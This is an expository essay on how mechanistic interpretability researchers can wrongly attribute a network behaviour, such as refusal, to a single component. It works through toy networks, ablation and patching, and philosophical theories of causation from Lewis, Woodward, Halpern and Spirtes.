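# Spurious causal claims about individual components of neural networks

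## What it means to say that one component caused a behaviour

Mechanistic interpretability researchers examine the numbers inside a neural network, as well as its inputs and outputs, to learn how it computes those outputs. They often state their findings as causal claims about one part of a network, such as that a particular attention head supplies a missing name or that a pattern of activity makes a chatbot refuse. Saphra and Wiegreffe explain in *Mechanistic?* (2024) that the word "mechanistic" in its narrowest technical sense requires a causal claim, but many researchers now use it for any inspection of a network's insides. The looser usage makes it easy to go from observing that a part is active when a behaviour occurs to claiming that the part causes the behaviour. A spurious attribution is a claim that a part caused a behaviour when it did not, or did not in the way or to the degree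 claimed.

### Inside a forward pass

A neural network is a long calculation whose constants, called weights, come from training. A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. One run of the calculation is called a forward pass. Each layer computes a new state from the previous one, and the last state is the output. The numbers in these states are called activations.

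Most current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. Both add their results to a running total, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the total after layer *n* as a plain sum:

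*h*ₙ = *h*₀ + (attention output + MLP output of layer 1) + … + (attention output + MLP output of layer *n*)

Here *h*₀ encodes the input tokens. Every later layer takes the total so far as its input, so changing an early term also changes the later terms. A head's full effect on the behaviour can therefore be much larger or smaller than its own term in the sum.

A component is any part of a network that a causal claim singles out. It may be a whole layer's output, an attention head, a neuron (a single number in a layer's activations), a direction (a weighted combination of many neurons), or a subspace (a set of such directions). Neurons and heads can be listed from the network's architecture, but finding a direction that mixes neurons takes an extra tool (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*). One such tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second model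 that learns to rebuild activations from a few active units at a time. Each unit has its own direction, called an SAE feature. Researchers started looking for directions because neurons, heads and layers had worked poorly as components. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that single neurons and single heads tend to be active for several unrelated things, and that whole layers are too coarse.

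An experiment also needs a behaviour metric, a number that measures the behaviour. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A common metric is the logit difference, here the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". A difference of 3 means that the model gives "Rome" about twenty times the probability of "Paris", since the ratio of the two probabilities is *e*³. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends this metric, partly because it also reveals components that push the model towards the wrong answer. For refusal, the metric might be the share of harmful requests that a chatbot turns down. The experiment supports causal claims only about what the metric measures. On Colosseum prompts alone, for example, the logit difference would not distinguish a head that recalls where landmarks are from one that raises "Rome" over "Paris"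 after any prompt.

### The network as a set of equations

A structural causal model is a list of variables together with an equation that sets each one from the others. A forward pass fits this form with nothing left over. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network as

*H*₁ = *f*₁(*X*), *H*₂ = *f*₂(*H*₁), *Y* = *f*₃(*H*₂)

where *X* is the input, *H*₁ and *H*₂ are the hidden layers and *Y* is the output. Chance enters only through the choice of input. Once *X* has a value, everything else follows.

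An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) therefore treats "what would the network produce if this activation had the value *v*?" as a well-defined question about any network. Researchers in the field mostly use two kinds of intervention.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with zero, its average over many inputs, or a value from an unrelated input. If the behaviour metric then falls, the behaviour depended on that output in some way under those conditions.

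Activation patching replaces a component's output on one input with its output on another. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) save an activation from "The Louvre is in" and insert it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model's scores move from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carried information that differs between the two prompts.

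In either case, the effect is the metric on the ordinary run minus the metric on the altered run. If the logit difference is 3 on the ordinary run and 1 on the altered run, the effect is 2. Researchers usually report the average effect over many prompts, which can hide opposite effects that cancel out. For example, a component that raises the metric by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the rest has an average effect of zero.

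Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers can measure and change a neural network's smallest variables with "perfect precision and accuracy", which they can't do with weather, brains or economies. In one sense, they add, the low-level causal facts are all known already, because the weights and equations account for every output. But that account is too long for anyone to follow, so researchers replace it with a short sentence about a head or a direction, and mistakes get in when they do.

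### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged causal questions on a ladder with three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one level does not by itself answer a question at a higher level. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the ladder to refusal, in which a chatbot declines a harmful request.

At the level of association, a researcher observes the model without intervening on it. She collects prompts, labels each by whether the model refused, and checks whether the activations at some layer predict the label. In symbols, she checks whether *p*(*y* | *h*) differs from *p*(*y*), where *h* stands for the activations and *y* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. If it does, refusal can be decoded from that layer, but this doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, or even that the model represents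 refusal there.

At the level of intervention, a researcher sets *h* to a chosen value *h*′ and lets the remaining layers run. Pearl's notation do(*h* := *h*′) distinguishes setting a value from observing it. If *p*(*y* | do(*h* := *h*′)) differs from the baseline, she can say that intervening on *h* changes refusal under the conditions she tested, but not that she has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round the model's refusals). Barez and colleagues express the same reservation about the well-known finding that a single direction in the residual stream steers models towards or away from refusing. They note that other, equally important structures may remain undiscovered.

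A counterfactual question is about one event that has already happened. For example, if a particular jailbreak succeeded, we can ask what change in the activations would have made the model refuse that prompt. A good answer applies only to that forward pass, unless a structural model connects it to other prompts. Everyday causal claims are often of this kind. "This head caused that answer" is about a single run, but the experiments behind such claims mostly report averages.

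Joshi and colleagues think standard patching is largely unable to answer counterfactual questions. Pearl's method has three steps: infer the unrecorded factors that shaped the observed run, make the change, and recompute with those factors held fixed. In their view, patching performs only the second step. This seems too strict for claims about activation values. Asiaee describes a network as having no unrecorded factors once the input is fixed, so rerunning the same prompt with the altered activation gives the counterfactual outcome, provided any random draws used to pick words also stay the same. Joshi and colleagues' view is more convincing for claims about concepts, such as "Had the model recognised the request as harmful, it would have refused." The network has no equation for the variable "recognised as harmful", so researchers must first decide which activations represent it and what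 stays fixed when it changes.

Researchers often describe their results in stronger causal terms than their methods support. Joshi and colleagues had language models classify 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, with human checks on a sample. In 53.5 per cent of the claims they scored, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supports. Typically, a paper called a patching result "the circuit" or said that a component "encodes" something. Excluding cases that rest only on such conventional phrases, the figure is 47 per cent. The study assessed only the wording, so the underlying experiments may be sound.

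### A perfect predictor with no effect

Suppose activations at one layer predict refusal very well. They might still have no effect on refusal, because an earlier layer might cause both. A network with two internal units is enough to show how misleading such a correlation can be.

Let *x* be 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. Unit A copies *x*, and unit B doubles A. The output score Y is positive when the model refuses and negative when it complies. It takes A directly and gives B a weight of zero:

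A = *x*, B = 2A, Y = 4A + 0·B − 2

| Run | *x* | A | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, ordinary run | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 (refuses) |
| Harmless request, ordinary run | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 (complies) |
| Harmful request, B set to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 (refuses) |
| Harmful request, A set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 (complies) |

On ordinary runs, B is 2 whenever the model refuses and 0 whenever it complies, so a classifier could predict refusal perfectly from B alone. But setting B to 0 doesn't change the refusal, while setting A to 0 stops it. B is correlated with refusal because both depend on A.

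If the last equation is instead Y = 2A + B − 2, every ordinary run gives the same numbers as before, so no record of A, B and Y, however long, could distinguish the two networks. But in the new network, setting B to 0 on a harmful request lowers Y from 2 to 0. Whether B is a cause therefore depends on an equation that we can't determine by observing ordinary runs. We can look up the weight on B in a toy network, but in a large model B's influence may pass through dozens of later layers, and the practical way to test for it is to change B and check whether the output changes.

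In real networks, too, being able to decode information doesn't show that it has an effect. The usual decoding tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict some property from activations. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the right answer in 73.9 per cent of the trials where the model had answered wrongly. Because a probe doesn't alter the computation, this result leaves open whether the right answer had no influence on the output or was outweighed by a stronger influence.

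Interventions can show whether a model uses the information that a probe finds. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested this in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the object tokens (the positions in the network that correspond to the objects) flipped predictions, although probes found little information about the count there. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from these tokens, but patching them no longer affected the prediction. Probe results can therefore suggest a causal role that a component doesn't have, or fail to reveal one that it does. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a similar difference among the SAE features used by a probe that separates true statements from false ones. Ablating features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped up to 27 per cent of outputs, compared with 6 per cent for features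 that mattered only to the probe and 1 per cent for random features.

### Six ways a claim can be spurious

The most familiar error is to conclude that a component causes a behaviour when it only correlates with it, and the standard remedy is to intervene on the component. Several other errors persist despite an intervention or result from one.

- Researchers take a correlate for a cause: the component is active whenever the behaviour occurs, as B is in the first toy network, but the output does not depend on it.
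- The intervention creates the effect: ablation or patching pushes the network into a state that it never enters in ordinary use, and the behaviour changes because of that state.
- The description creates the cause: someone redraws the variables, for instance by naming a new combination of neurons, and a "cause" appears that an equally accurate description of the same network lacks.
- Researchers single out one of several equal causes: the credit goes to one attention head, say, when others do the same work or take over as soon as an experimenter disables it.
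- The component is causal but its label is wrong: a direction does control refusal, but it tracks the mention of certain demographic groups, and the researchers have named it "toxicity".
- Chance produces the finding: among thousands of components tested on a limited set of prompts, a few will seem to matter by luck.

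## What different theories of causation count as a cause

Unit B in the earlier toy network was an easy case, because switching it off left the refusal in place, while switching off A stopped the refusal. Cases are harder when ablating a component changes nothing, although the component seems to have produced the output. Philosophers have argued about such cases for half a century, mostly using examples about assassins, forest fires and rocks thrown at bottles, and they still define "cause" in ways that lead to different conclusions. Two interpretability researchers can therefore run the same ablation, get the same numbers and disagree about whether an attention head caused an answer.

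### Two small networks

In the *max network*, unit *h*₁ is 1 when a request mentions explosives, and unit *h*₂ is 1 when it mentions hacking. The output is *y* = max(*h*₁, *h*₂), and the model refuses when *y* is 1, so either unit is enough for a refusal. The request in this example mentions both topics.

In the *backup network*, *h*₁ supplies a correct answer, and *h*₂ supplies the same answer only if *h*₁ is off:

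*h*₂ = 1 − *h*₁, *y* = max(*h*₁, *h*₂)

Here *y* = 1 means that the model answers correctly. On the run to consider, *h*₁ is 1, which keeps *h*₂ at 0.

| Network | Run | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | Ordinary run | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Max | *h*₁ set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Max | *h*₂ set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Max | Both set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup | Ordinary run | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Backup | *h*₁ set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
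| Backup | *h*₁ set to 0, *h*₂ kept at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Philosophers call the max case overdetermination, in which two factors are present, each would have been enough to produce the effect, and neither is a better candidate for its cause. The backup case is preemption, in which one factor produces the effect and thereby stops a substitute from producing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022), almost everyone judges that the preempting factor is a cause. A definition that fails to pick out *h*₁ in the backup network therefore has a serious problem. Opinions about overdetermination are much less settled, so the max network is a weaker test. These cases matter outside philosophy because trained models also contain redundancy.

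### Dependence and chains of dependence

In *Causation* (1973), the philosopher David Lewis defined causal dependence by the difference a cause makes. An event *e* depends causally on a distinct event *c* if both happened and *e* would not have happened without *c*. To decide what would have happened without *c*, Lewis considers the possible worlds without *c* that are most like ours. These worlds share our history until just before *c*, when a small "miracle" removes it. So if a barometer had shown a higher reading, the air pressure would have been the same and the barometer would have been wrong.

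Ablation follows the same rule. An experimenter who sets B to 0 leaves A unchanged and doesn't infer that A must also have been 0.

For Lewis, dependence is enough for causation, but causation doesn't require it. A causal chain is a sequence of events in which each depends on the one before, and *c* is a cause of *e* if some chain leads from *c* to *e*. In the backup network, *y* doesn't depend on *h*₁, because *h*₂ takes over. But suppose that *h*₁ reaches the output through an intermediate unit *m*:

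*m* = *h*₁, *h*₂ = 1 − *h*₁, *y* = max(*m*, *h*₂)

If *h*₁ had been 0, *m* would have been 0, so *m* depends on *h*₁. If *m* had been 0 while *h*₁ stayed at 1, *h*₁ would have kept the backup off and *y* would have been 0, so *y* depends on *m*. This chain of dependence from *h*₁ through *m* to *y* makes *h*₁ a cause of *y*.

This solution needs an intermediate after the point at which *h*₁ switches off the backup and before the two routes meet at *y*. If the backup took its input from *m* instead, with *h*₂ = 1 − *m*, setting *m* to 0 would switch it on, and there would be no chain. The max network has no chain either, so neither of its units is a cause by itself. Lewis left such cases aside in 1973 because he lacked "firm naive opinions" about them.

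Redundancy remained the main objection to the theory. One reply is to describe the effect so precisely that any change produces a different effect, but Lewis's *Postscripts to "Causation"* (1986) rejects this as a general solution. It would make each of the eight bullets that kill a man a cause of his death, since he would have died a slightly different death from seven. But if a victim eats a large dinner before the poisoned chocolates, the poison acts a little more slowly, so the dinner would also be a cause of his death. The same problem arises with a behaviour metric. Almost every component in the model is a cause of the effect "the logit difference was exactly 3.142", while far fewer are causes of "the model answered Rome".

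Lewis's postscripts contain two better replies. The first is that even if neither unit in the max network is a cause, the larger event made up of both is one, since *y* would have been 0 without it. The refusal therefore still has a cause. The second is quasi-dependence, which counts a process as causal if processes just like it, under the same laws, would show dependence in most other surroundings. The route from *h*₁ to *y* passes this test in both networks, because *y* would depend on *h*₁ if *h*₂ were absent. By the same reasoning, *h*₂ is a cause in the max network.

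Lewis later gave up quasi-dependence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* calls his final version a fairly radical revision, prompted by doubts about preemption. A case in Lewis's *Causation as Influence* (2004) is directly relevant to experimenters. A major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!" to soldiers who obey the higher rank when orders conflict. The soldiers advance because of the major, yet they would have advanced if the major had been silent, and the sergeant's order may have reached them without interruption.

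Let 1 stand for "advance", −1 for "retreat" and 0 for silence, and let *y* equal the major's order unless it is 0, in which case *y* equals the sergeant's. If both orders are 1, setting the major's to 0 leaves *y* at 1, so zero ablation shows no effect. Setting the major's order to −1 changes *y* to −1, while doing the same to the sergeant's has no effect. Lewis's revised theory uses such alterations by treating causation as influence, meaning that changes in whether, when or how the cause happens would change whether, when or how the effect happens. For a network, this is a reason to patch in activations from a contrasting prompt as well as to ablate.

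### Interventions and what makes them surgical

Interventionism, which the philosopher James Woodward developed alongside Pearl's work, is closer to ablation and patching. It holds that *X* causes *Y* if some intervention on *X* would change *Y* under some background conditions. An intervention must be surgical, meaning that any change in *Y* can only have come about through the change to *X*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists four requirements for an intervention, which apply to a network as follows.

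- The intervention alone determines *X* and overrides its usual causes. Overwriting an activation does this.
- The intervention affects *Y* only through *X*. A drug trial breaks this rule if the act of taking a pill makes patients feel better, and a patch breaks it if it overwrites part of *h*₂ along with *h*₁.
- Nothing that causes the intervention also affects *Y* by another route. A researcher who ablated *h*₁ only on harmless requests would break this rule, because the model would comply more often on those runs whatever *h*₁ did.
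- The other causes of *Y* keep their values, apart from those on the path from *X* to *Y*.

Rerunning the same prompt with one unit overwritten meets all four requirements.

The size of an effect depends on the background. In the max network, changing *h*₁ from 0 to 1 while *h*₂ has the value *b* changes the output by

max(1, *b*) − max(0, *b*) = 1 − *b*

The effect of *h*₁ on refusal is 1 when *h*₂ is off and 0 when *h*₂ is on. Since *h*₁ has an effect in at least one background, it is a cause of refusal in general, and so is *h*₂ by the same calculation. This doesn't show that *h*₁ made a difference on the request that mentions both topics.

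The backup network shows the difference between total and direct causes. *X* is a total cause of *Y* if intervening on *X* changes *Y* while everything in between responds as usual. *h*₁ is not a total cause of *y*, because *y* is 1 whether *h*₁ is 0 or 1. *X* is a direct cause of *Y* if intervening on *X* changes *Y* while further interventions hold all the other variables fixed. *h*₁ is a direct cause of *y*, because *y* follows *h*₁ when *h*₂ is fixed at 0. Geneticists use the same procedure when they suspect that one gene stands in for another. They inactivate the suspected backup and then vary the main gene.

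Critics object that the definition is circular, since it explains causing in terms of intervening, and to intervene on something is to cause it to change. Woodward concedes that the theory doesn't reduce causation to anything simpler. But he replies that an experimenter can check that a change to *X* is surgical without already knowing whether *X* causes *Y*, by using what she knows about the change and the other causes of *Y*. This reply works well for a network, because a programmer can inspect the code that overwrites *h*₁ and confirm that it alters nothing else before anyone looks at the output.

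A more practical worry is that the interventionist standard is easy to meet. In a large model, almost any component will change the output if someone sets it to an extreme enough value on a suitable prompt. An interventionist claim therefore gives little information unless its author states the values compared and the prompts used.

### The cause of one particular output

Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, worked with Pearl on a definition of *actual* causation, which concerns what caused a particular event. Their definition went through several versions. The one now in use comes from Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. It applies to a structural causal model and one setting of its inputs. A set of variables **X** having the values **x** is a cause of an outcome φ if three conditions hold:

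1. **X** = **x** and φ both actually occur.
2. There are other values **x**′ for **X**, and a set **W** of other variables (possibly empty), such that changing **X** to **x**′ while holding **W** at its actual values makes φ false.
3. No smaller part of **X** meets the first two conditions.

The second condition, which contains the main idea, allows an experimenter to hold other parts of the system fixed while she changes the suspected cause, but only at their actual values. The third condition removes irrelevant extras. Without it, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

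In the backup network, if *h*₂ is frozen at its actual value of 0, changing *h*₁ to 0 makes *y* equal 0, so *h*₁ is a cause. This works without an intermediate unit, and also in the variant where Lewis's chain failed, in which the backup takes its input from *m*. Changing *h*₂ never makes *y* equal 0, so the idle backup is not a cause.

In the max network, changing *h*₁ alone leaves *y* at 1, whether *h*₂ runs freely or stays frozen at 1. Changing *h*₂ alone also leaves *y* at 1, but changing both makes *y* 0. The pair is therefore the cause, and Halpern calls each unit *part of a cause*. In one of his examples, which has the same equation, lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match, and either would have burned it down. If the fire had needed both, the equation would use min instead of max, and each would have been a cause in its own right. The definition distinguishes these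 two situations, which people often conflate when they say two components are "both involved".

Applying the definition to a real network takes a lot of computation. In *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) searched for every minimal cause of single predictions, such as a decision that a loan applicant is high-risk. These causes were facts about the input, not components of the network. Each variable may belong to the suspected cause, stay frozen or run freely, so 28 variables give about 3²⁸, or 2.3 × 10¹³, combinations. Their method rules out large groups of combinations at once and finished such cases within three minutes. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, would give about 5 × 10⁶⁸ combinations, so researchers can test only the combinations of components that they already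 suspect. Strobel and colleagues also found more than one minimal cause in 68.7 per cent of their test cases, so finding one cause of an output is weak evidence that it is the only one.

The most serious objection is that whether something counts as a cause can depend on which variables the model includes. When an input leaves *h*₁ at 0 in the backup network, *h*₂ comes on and supplies the correct answer. In a model with only *h*₁, *h*₂ and *y*, *h*₁ being off did not cause that answer, because switching *h*₁ on would have given the same one. If the model also includes the intermediate unit *m*, which only copies *h*₁, the result changes. With *m* held at 0, switching *h*₁ on turns *h*₂ off and nothing reaches the output through *m*, so *y* falls to 0. In this model, *h*₁ being off counts as a cause of the correct answer.

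In *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014), Halpern answers such objections by arguing that each example fits two stories, and that extra variables show which one is meant. Someone who includes *m* cares about the route that led to the answer, and *h*₁ did make a difference along that route. This is a fair reply as long as researchers choose the variables for a reason and state it.

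Halpern's other remedy is to discount abnormal situations, such as one in which *h*₁ is on and its copy *m* is off. Rosenberg and Glymour, in their review of Halpern's book *Actual Causality*, show that this can exclude a real cause. In a standard preemption story, Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's would have. To show that Suzy's throw was the cause, one must imagine that she doesn't throw and that Billy, an accurate thrower, misses. If abnormal situations don't count, Suzy's throw is no longer a cause by itself. The same problem arises for *h*₁ in the backup network, because showing that it is a cause requires a state with both units off, which the network's own equations never produce. A researcher who refuses to consider unnatural internal states therefore has no way to identify a preempting cause.

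Rosenberg and Glymour also object to how Halpern's definition treats components that pass on a signal. Suppose *h*₂ copies *h*₁, and either one can switch on the output. Under Halpern's definition, *h*₁ is the cause and *h*₂ isn't part of it. They compare this to a gang whose members all shoot a victim on their leader's orders, and find it intolerable that only the leader counts as a cause of the death. But they accept the answer for machines, where it identifies the part to repair. The same reasoning applies to a network if the aim is to change the output, but leaving out *h*₂ would be a mistake if the aim is to list every component that carried the signal.

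### Tracing a continuous process

The accounts so far all define a cause by what would happen if something were different. The philosophers Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe focused instead on the physical connection between cause and effect. In a simple version of their view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts with interventionism, *c* causes *e* only if an unbroken process in space and time connects them and transfers energy, momentum or another conserved quantity.

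For interpretability, a theory that traces causal processes through a neural network should follow the calculation rather than the energy, since the hardware carries out a multiplication whether a unit's value is 0 or 1. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define mechanistic interpretability partly by its search for "causal-mechanistic" explanations. They call an explanation explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it gives at each layer closely match the model's activations there, so matching the outputs is not enough.

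The backup network outputs 1 on every input, so "it always outputs 1" predicts its behaviour perfectly but doesn't explain how it works. A layer-by-layer trace shows that on the ordinary run *h*₁ sends a 1 to *y* and *h*₂ sends a 0, so *h*₁ produced the answer. In the max network both units send a 1, so they have an equal claim to be causes, even though removing either one alone would have made no difference.

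Process theories have difficulty with absences. A gardener's failure to water a plant seems to cause its death, but nothing passes from the gardener to the plant. Networks have many similar connections because weights can be negative. If *h*₁ switches off a unit that would have blocked a refusal, *h*₁ brings about the refusal without sending anything along that route. Dowe replies that absences stand in a relation connected to causation but distinct from it. Those who trace calculations can answer more simply that a 0 is a value like any other, which a layer-by-layer explanation also has to get right.

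A complete trace also includes activity that makes no difference, such as unit B's in the earlier network. Deciding which steps matter still requires interventions.

### One output or a type of behaviour

Some of these disagreements disappear once we distinguish three kinds of causal claim. Philosophers call a claim about particular events a token claim, as in "the drought caused the famine". A type claim is about events of a certain kind, as in "drowsy driving causes crashes". A third kind relates quantities, as in "how much I water my plant influences how tall it grows". Interpretability researchers make all three: "this head caused that answer", "this head causes refusals", and "the strength of this direction influences how often the model refuses".

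Lewis pointed out that a type claim, a sentence of the form "*C*-events cause *E*-events", has several readings. "This head causes refusals" might mean that it has caused at least one refusal, that every refusal has the head's activity among its causes, or that the head causes a refusal whenever it is active. One successful ablation establishes the first reading, which is the weakest. To support the second, a researcher must collect refusals and test the head on each. To support the third, she must test it on occasions when it is active, including any on which the model complied. In the max network, *h*₁ has caused some refusals, but not those that mention only hacking.

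Interventionism suits claims about what generally causes what (type claims) and claims about quantities, such as the claim that steering a model with a direction changes its outputs or that ablating a component has a certain average effect. An average effect doesn't establish what caused a single output, because effects can differ between prompts.

For a claim about one output, such as why a certain jailbreak succeeded, Halpern's definition fits best, because it starts from the components' actual values on that run and can count a component as a cause even if a backup would have produced the same output. Lewis's chains suit a claim that names the intermediate steps, for example that one head passed a name to another head, which then raised that name's logit. Such a claim needs evidence for each link, but it wouldn't be refuted if removing the first head left the answer unchanged.

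The mechanist standard is the right one for claims about how a model computes something, such as the algorithm it uses for addition. These claims require evidence about the intermediate values, which an experiment that records only changes in the output can't provide.

A researcher who applies the wrong standard can draw a false conclusion from a sound experiment. In the backup network, ablating *h*₁ has no effect on any prompt. A researcher can correctly report that the model's accuracy doesn't depend on *h*₁, but she would be wrong to add that *h*₁ didn't produce the answer on the ordinary run.

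## How the choice of description can create a cause

All these theories of causation start from a list of events or variables that someone has to choose. A bad choice can make a true statement about what would have happened look like a causal discovery. Suppose a researcher lists "the head was active" and "the head had the value 3.7" as two events on the same run. If the head had not been active, it would not have had the value 3.7, but the first event did not cause the second, because both phrases describe the same activation.

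### Too many events

Lewis's theory is open to this problem because it defines causal dependence in terms of such statements. In *Events* (1986) he therefore asks which descriptions pick out events that can be causes and effects.

Lewis's theory applies only to distinct events, and he explains "distinct" with the case of John, who says "Hello" too loudly. Lewis accepts two events here, a greeting and a loud greeting, because their causes and effects differ. The greeting made Fred greet John in return, and would have done so even if John had spoken softly. John's tension helped to cause the loud greeting, but not the greeting. But the loud greeting could not have happened without the greeting, so the two are not distinct, and the dependence between them is not causal. Parts and wholes are not distinct either. Writing "rr" is part of writing "Larry", not a cause of it. A direction's value is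 likewise part of its layer's state, so it would be a mistake to say that the layer's state caused it.

Requiring cause and effect to be distinct events doesn't rule out every spurious cause. Suppose Fred's talking makes Ted laugh, and we also list an event called "Fred's talking-or-walking". Without that event Fred would not have talked and Ted would not have laughed, so it too seems to be a cause. Lewis finds this plainly wrong. Since the counterfactual is true and the laughing is a separate event, he concludes that there is no such event as the talking-or-walking. He objects only to alternatives that are too varied, and admits that he has no precise test for this. He accepts a stamping as an event, for example, even though it might be a stamping of the left foot or of the right. A researcher makes a similar mistake if she ablates heads 3 and 9 together, sees the answer change, and calls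 "head 3 or head 9" the cause when head 9 does nothing.

Descriptions can also be too detailed. Suppose a doctor delays a patient's death from 4:08 to 4:12. If the time is an essential part of the event, the death at 4:12 would not have happened without the doctor, so the doctor would count as having caused it. Lewis rejects this way of describing the death because it would make doctors causes of the deaths they delay.

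### An idle unit that becomes a cause

In these examples the odd wording is a warning. Arithmetic can produce the same kind of error with variables that look perfectly ordinary. Take a network whose output copies one unit and ignores another:

*y* = *h*₁

Now describe the same two units with two new variables:

*u* = *h*₁ + *h*₂, *v* = *h*₂

Nothing is lost, because anyone who knows *u* and *v* can recover *h*₁ as *u* − *v*. The output equation becomes

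*y* = *u* − *v*

In this equation *v* has a weight of −1, so if we hold *u* fixed and raise *v* by 1, *y* falls by 1. But *v* is another name for *h*₂, which has no effect on the output.

| Run | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *u* | *v* | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| *v* set to 2, *u* held at 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| *h*₂ set to 2, *h*₁ held at 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

In the second row, *h*₁ and *h*₂ must still add up to 4, so when *h*₂ rises to 2, *h*₁ has to fall to 2. The intervention on *v* therefore also changes *h*₁, and the change in *h*₁ is what changes the output.

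Interventionists require an intervention on one cause to leave the output's other causes unchanged. The second row meets this requirement if the variables are *u* and *v*, because *u* stayed at 4, but breaks it if they are *h*₁ and *h*₂. Whether an intervention is surgical therefore depends on the choice of variables.

This method can give any idle unit an apparent effect of any size. Let *v* = *h*₂ be the idle unit, and replace the real cause, *h*₁, with *u* = *h*₁ + *c*·*h*₂, where *c* is any number. Then *y* = *h*₁ = *u* − *c*·*v*, so raising *v* by 1 with *u* fixed lowers *y* by *c*. If *c* is 100, the idle unit seems to have a hundred times the effect of *u*. The choice of variables can also hide a real cause. If *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ and the variables are *h*₁ and *q* = *h*₁ + *h*₂, then *y* = *q*. Changing *h*₁ with *q* fixed doesn't change *y*, because *h*₂ changes by the same amount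 in the opposite direction.

For a layer with many units, let the vector *h* hold their values and let *z* = *Mh* be the new variables, where *M* is an invertible matrix. Raising one new variable by 1 while holding the others fixed adds the matching column of *M*⁻¹ to *h*. In the example, the column for *v* is (−1, 1), so raising *v* by 1 lowers *h*₁ by 1 and raises *h*₂ by 1. Each column of *M*⁻¹ generally depends on all of *M*, so what it means to change one variable depends on how the researcher has defined all the others. Researchers have the same freedom when they choose an alignment map, which matches parts of a network's state to the variables of an algorithm.

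Hoffmann-Kolss (2023), in *What Can Causal Powers Do for Interventionism?*, constructs a similar error from yes-or-no variables. A woman who is allergic to apples has a headache but no rash. She has eaten no apples and taken no painkiller. Let *Z* be 1 if she eats apples or takes no painkiller, so *Z* starts at 1. To test whether the headache affects the rash, an experimenter gives her a painkiller and holds the other variables fixed, including *Z*. But after the painkiller, *Z* can stay at 1 only if she eats an apple. Her headache goes away and a rash appears, so the headache seems to have been preventing the rash. Hoffmann-Kolss would exclude variables like *Z*, which join very different causal powers with an "or".

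### Equivalent sets of variables

The obvious reply is that *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the real variables and *u* is an artificial mixture. Spirtes (2007), in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, shows why this is hard to justify in general. He imagines two particles that stay where they are on a line, at positions *p*₁ and *p*₂, and describes them with

*C* = 2*p*₁ + *p*₂, *D* = *p*₁ + 2*p*₂

Each pair of numbers determines the other. If both particles are at 1, *C* and *D* are both 3. Changing *C* to 0 while keeping *D* at 3 puts the first particle at −1 and the second at 2, so changing one variable moves both particles. Likewise, moving only the first particle changes both *C* and *D*.

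Redescription can also create correlations. If the two positions vary independently and by the same amount, *C* and *D* have a correlation of 0.8, although neither causes the other and no third thing causes both. In another of Spirtes's examples, one variable causes a second. When he rewrites that system in mixed variables and lets it settle, each new variable appears to cause the other.

Spirtes considers one good reason to prefer the positions. The particles are in different places, so changing *C* alone would require two perfectly coordinated changes at a distance, which nothing could reliably produce without a signal faster than light. He doubts that this reason applies to many other cases. Intelligence and personality don't occupy separate regions of a person, and a drug might change the total of two substances in the blood without changing the difference between them. The reason is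 weaker still for a neural network, because a program can overwrite two units in one step even though they are stored in separate places in memory. Interpretability researchers also study directions, which combine units by design.

Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends Spirtes's result to linear structural equation models in general, in which each variable is a weighted sum of others plus an error term. He then asks how much the ability to intervene, or a preference for simpler systems, can help in choosing between sets of variables.

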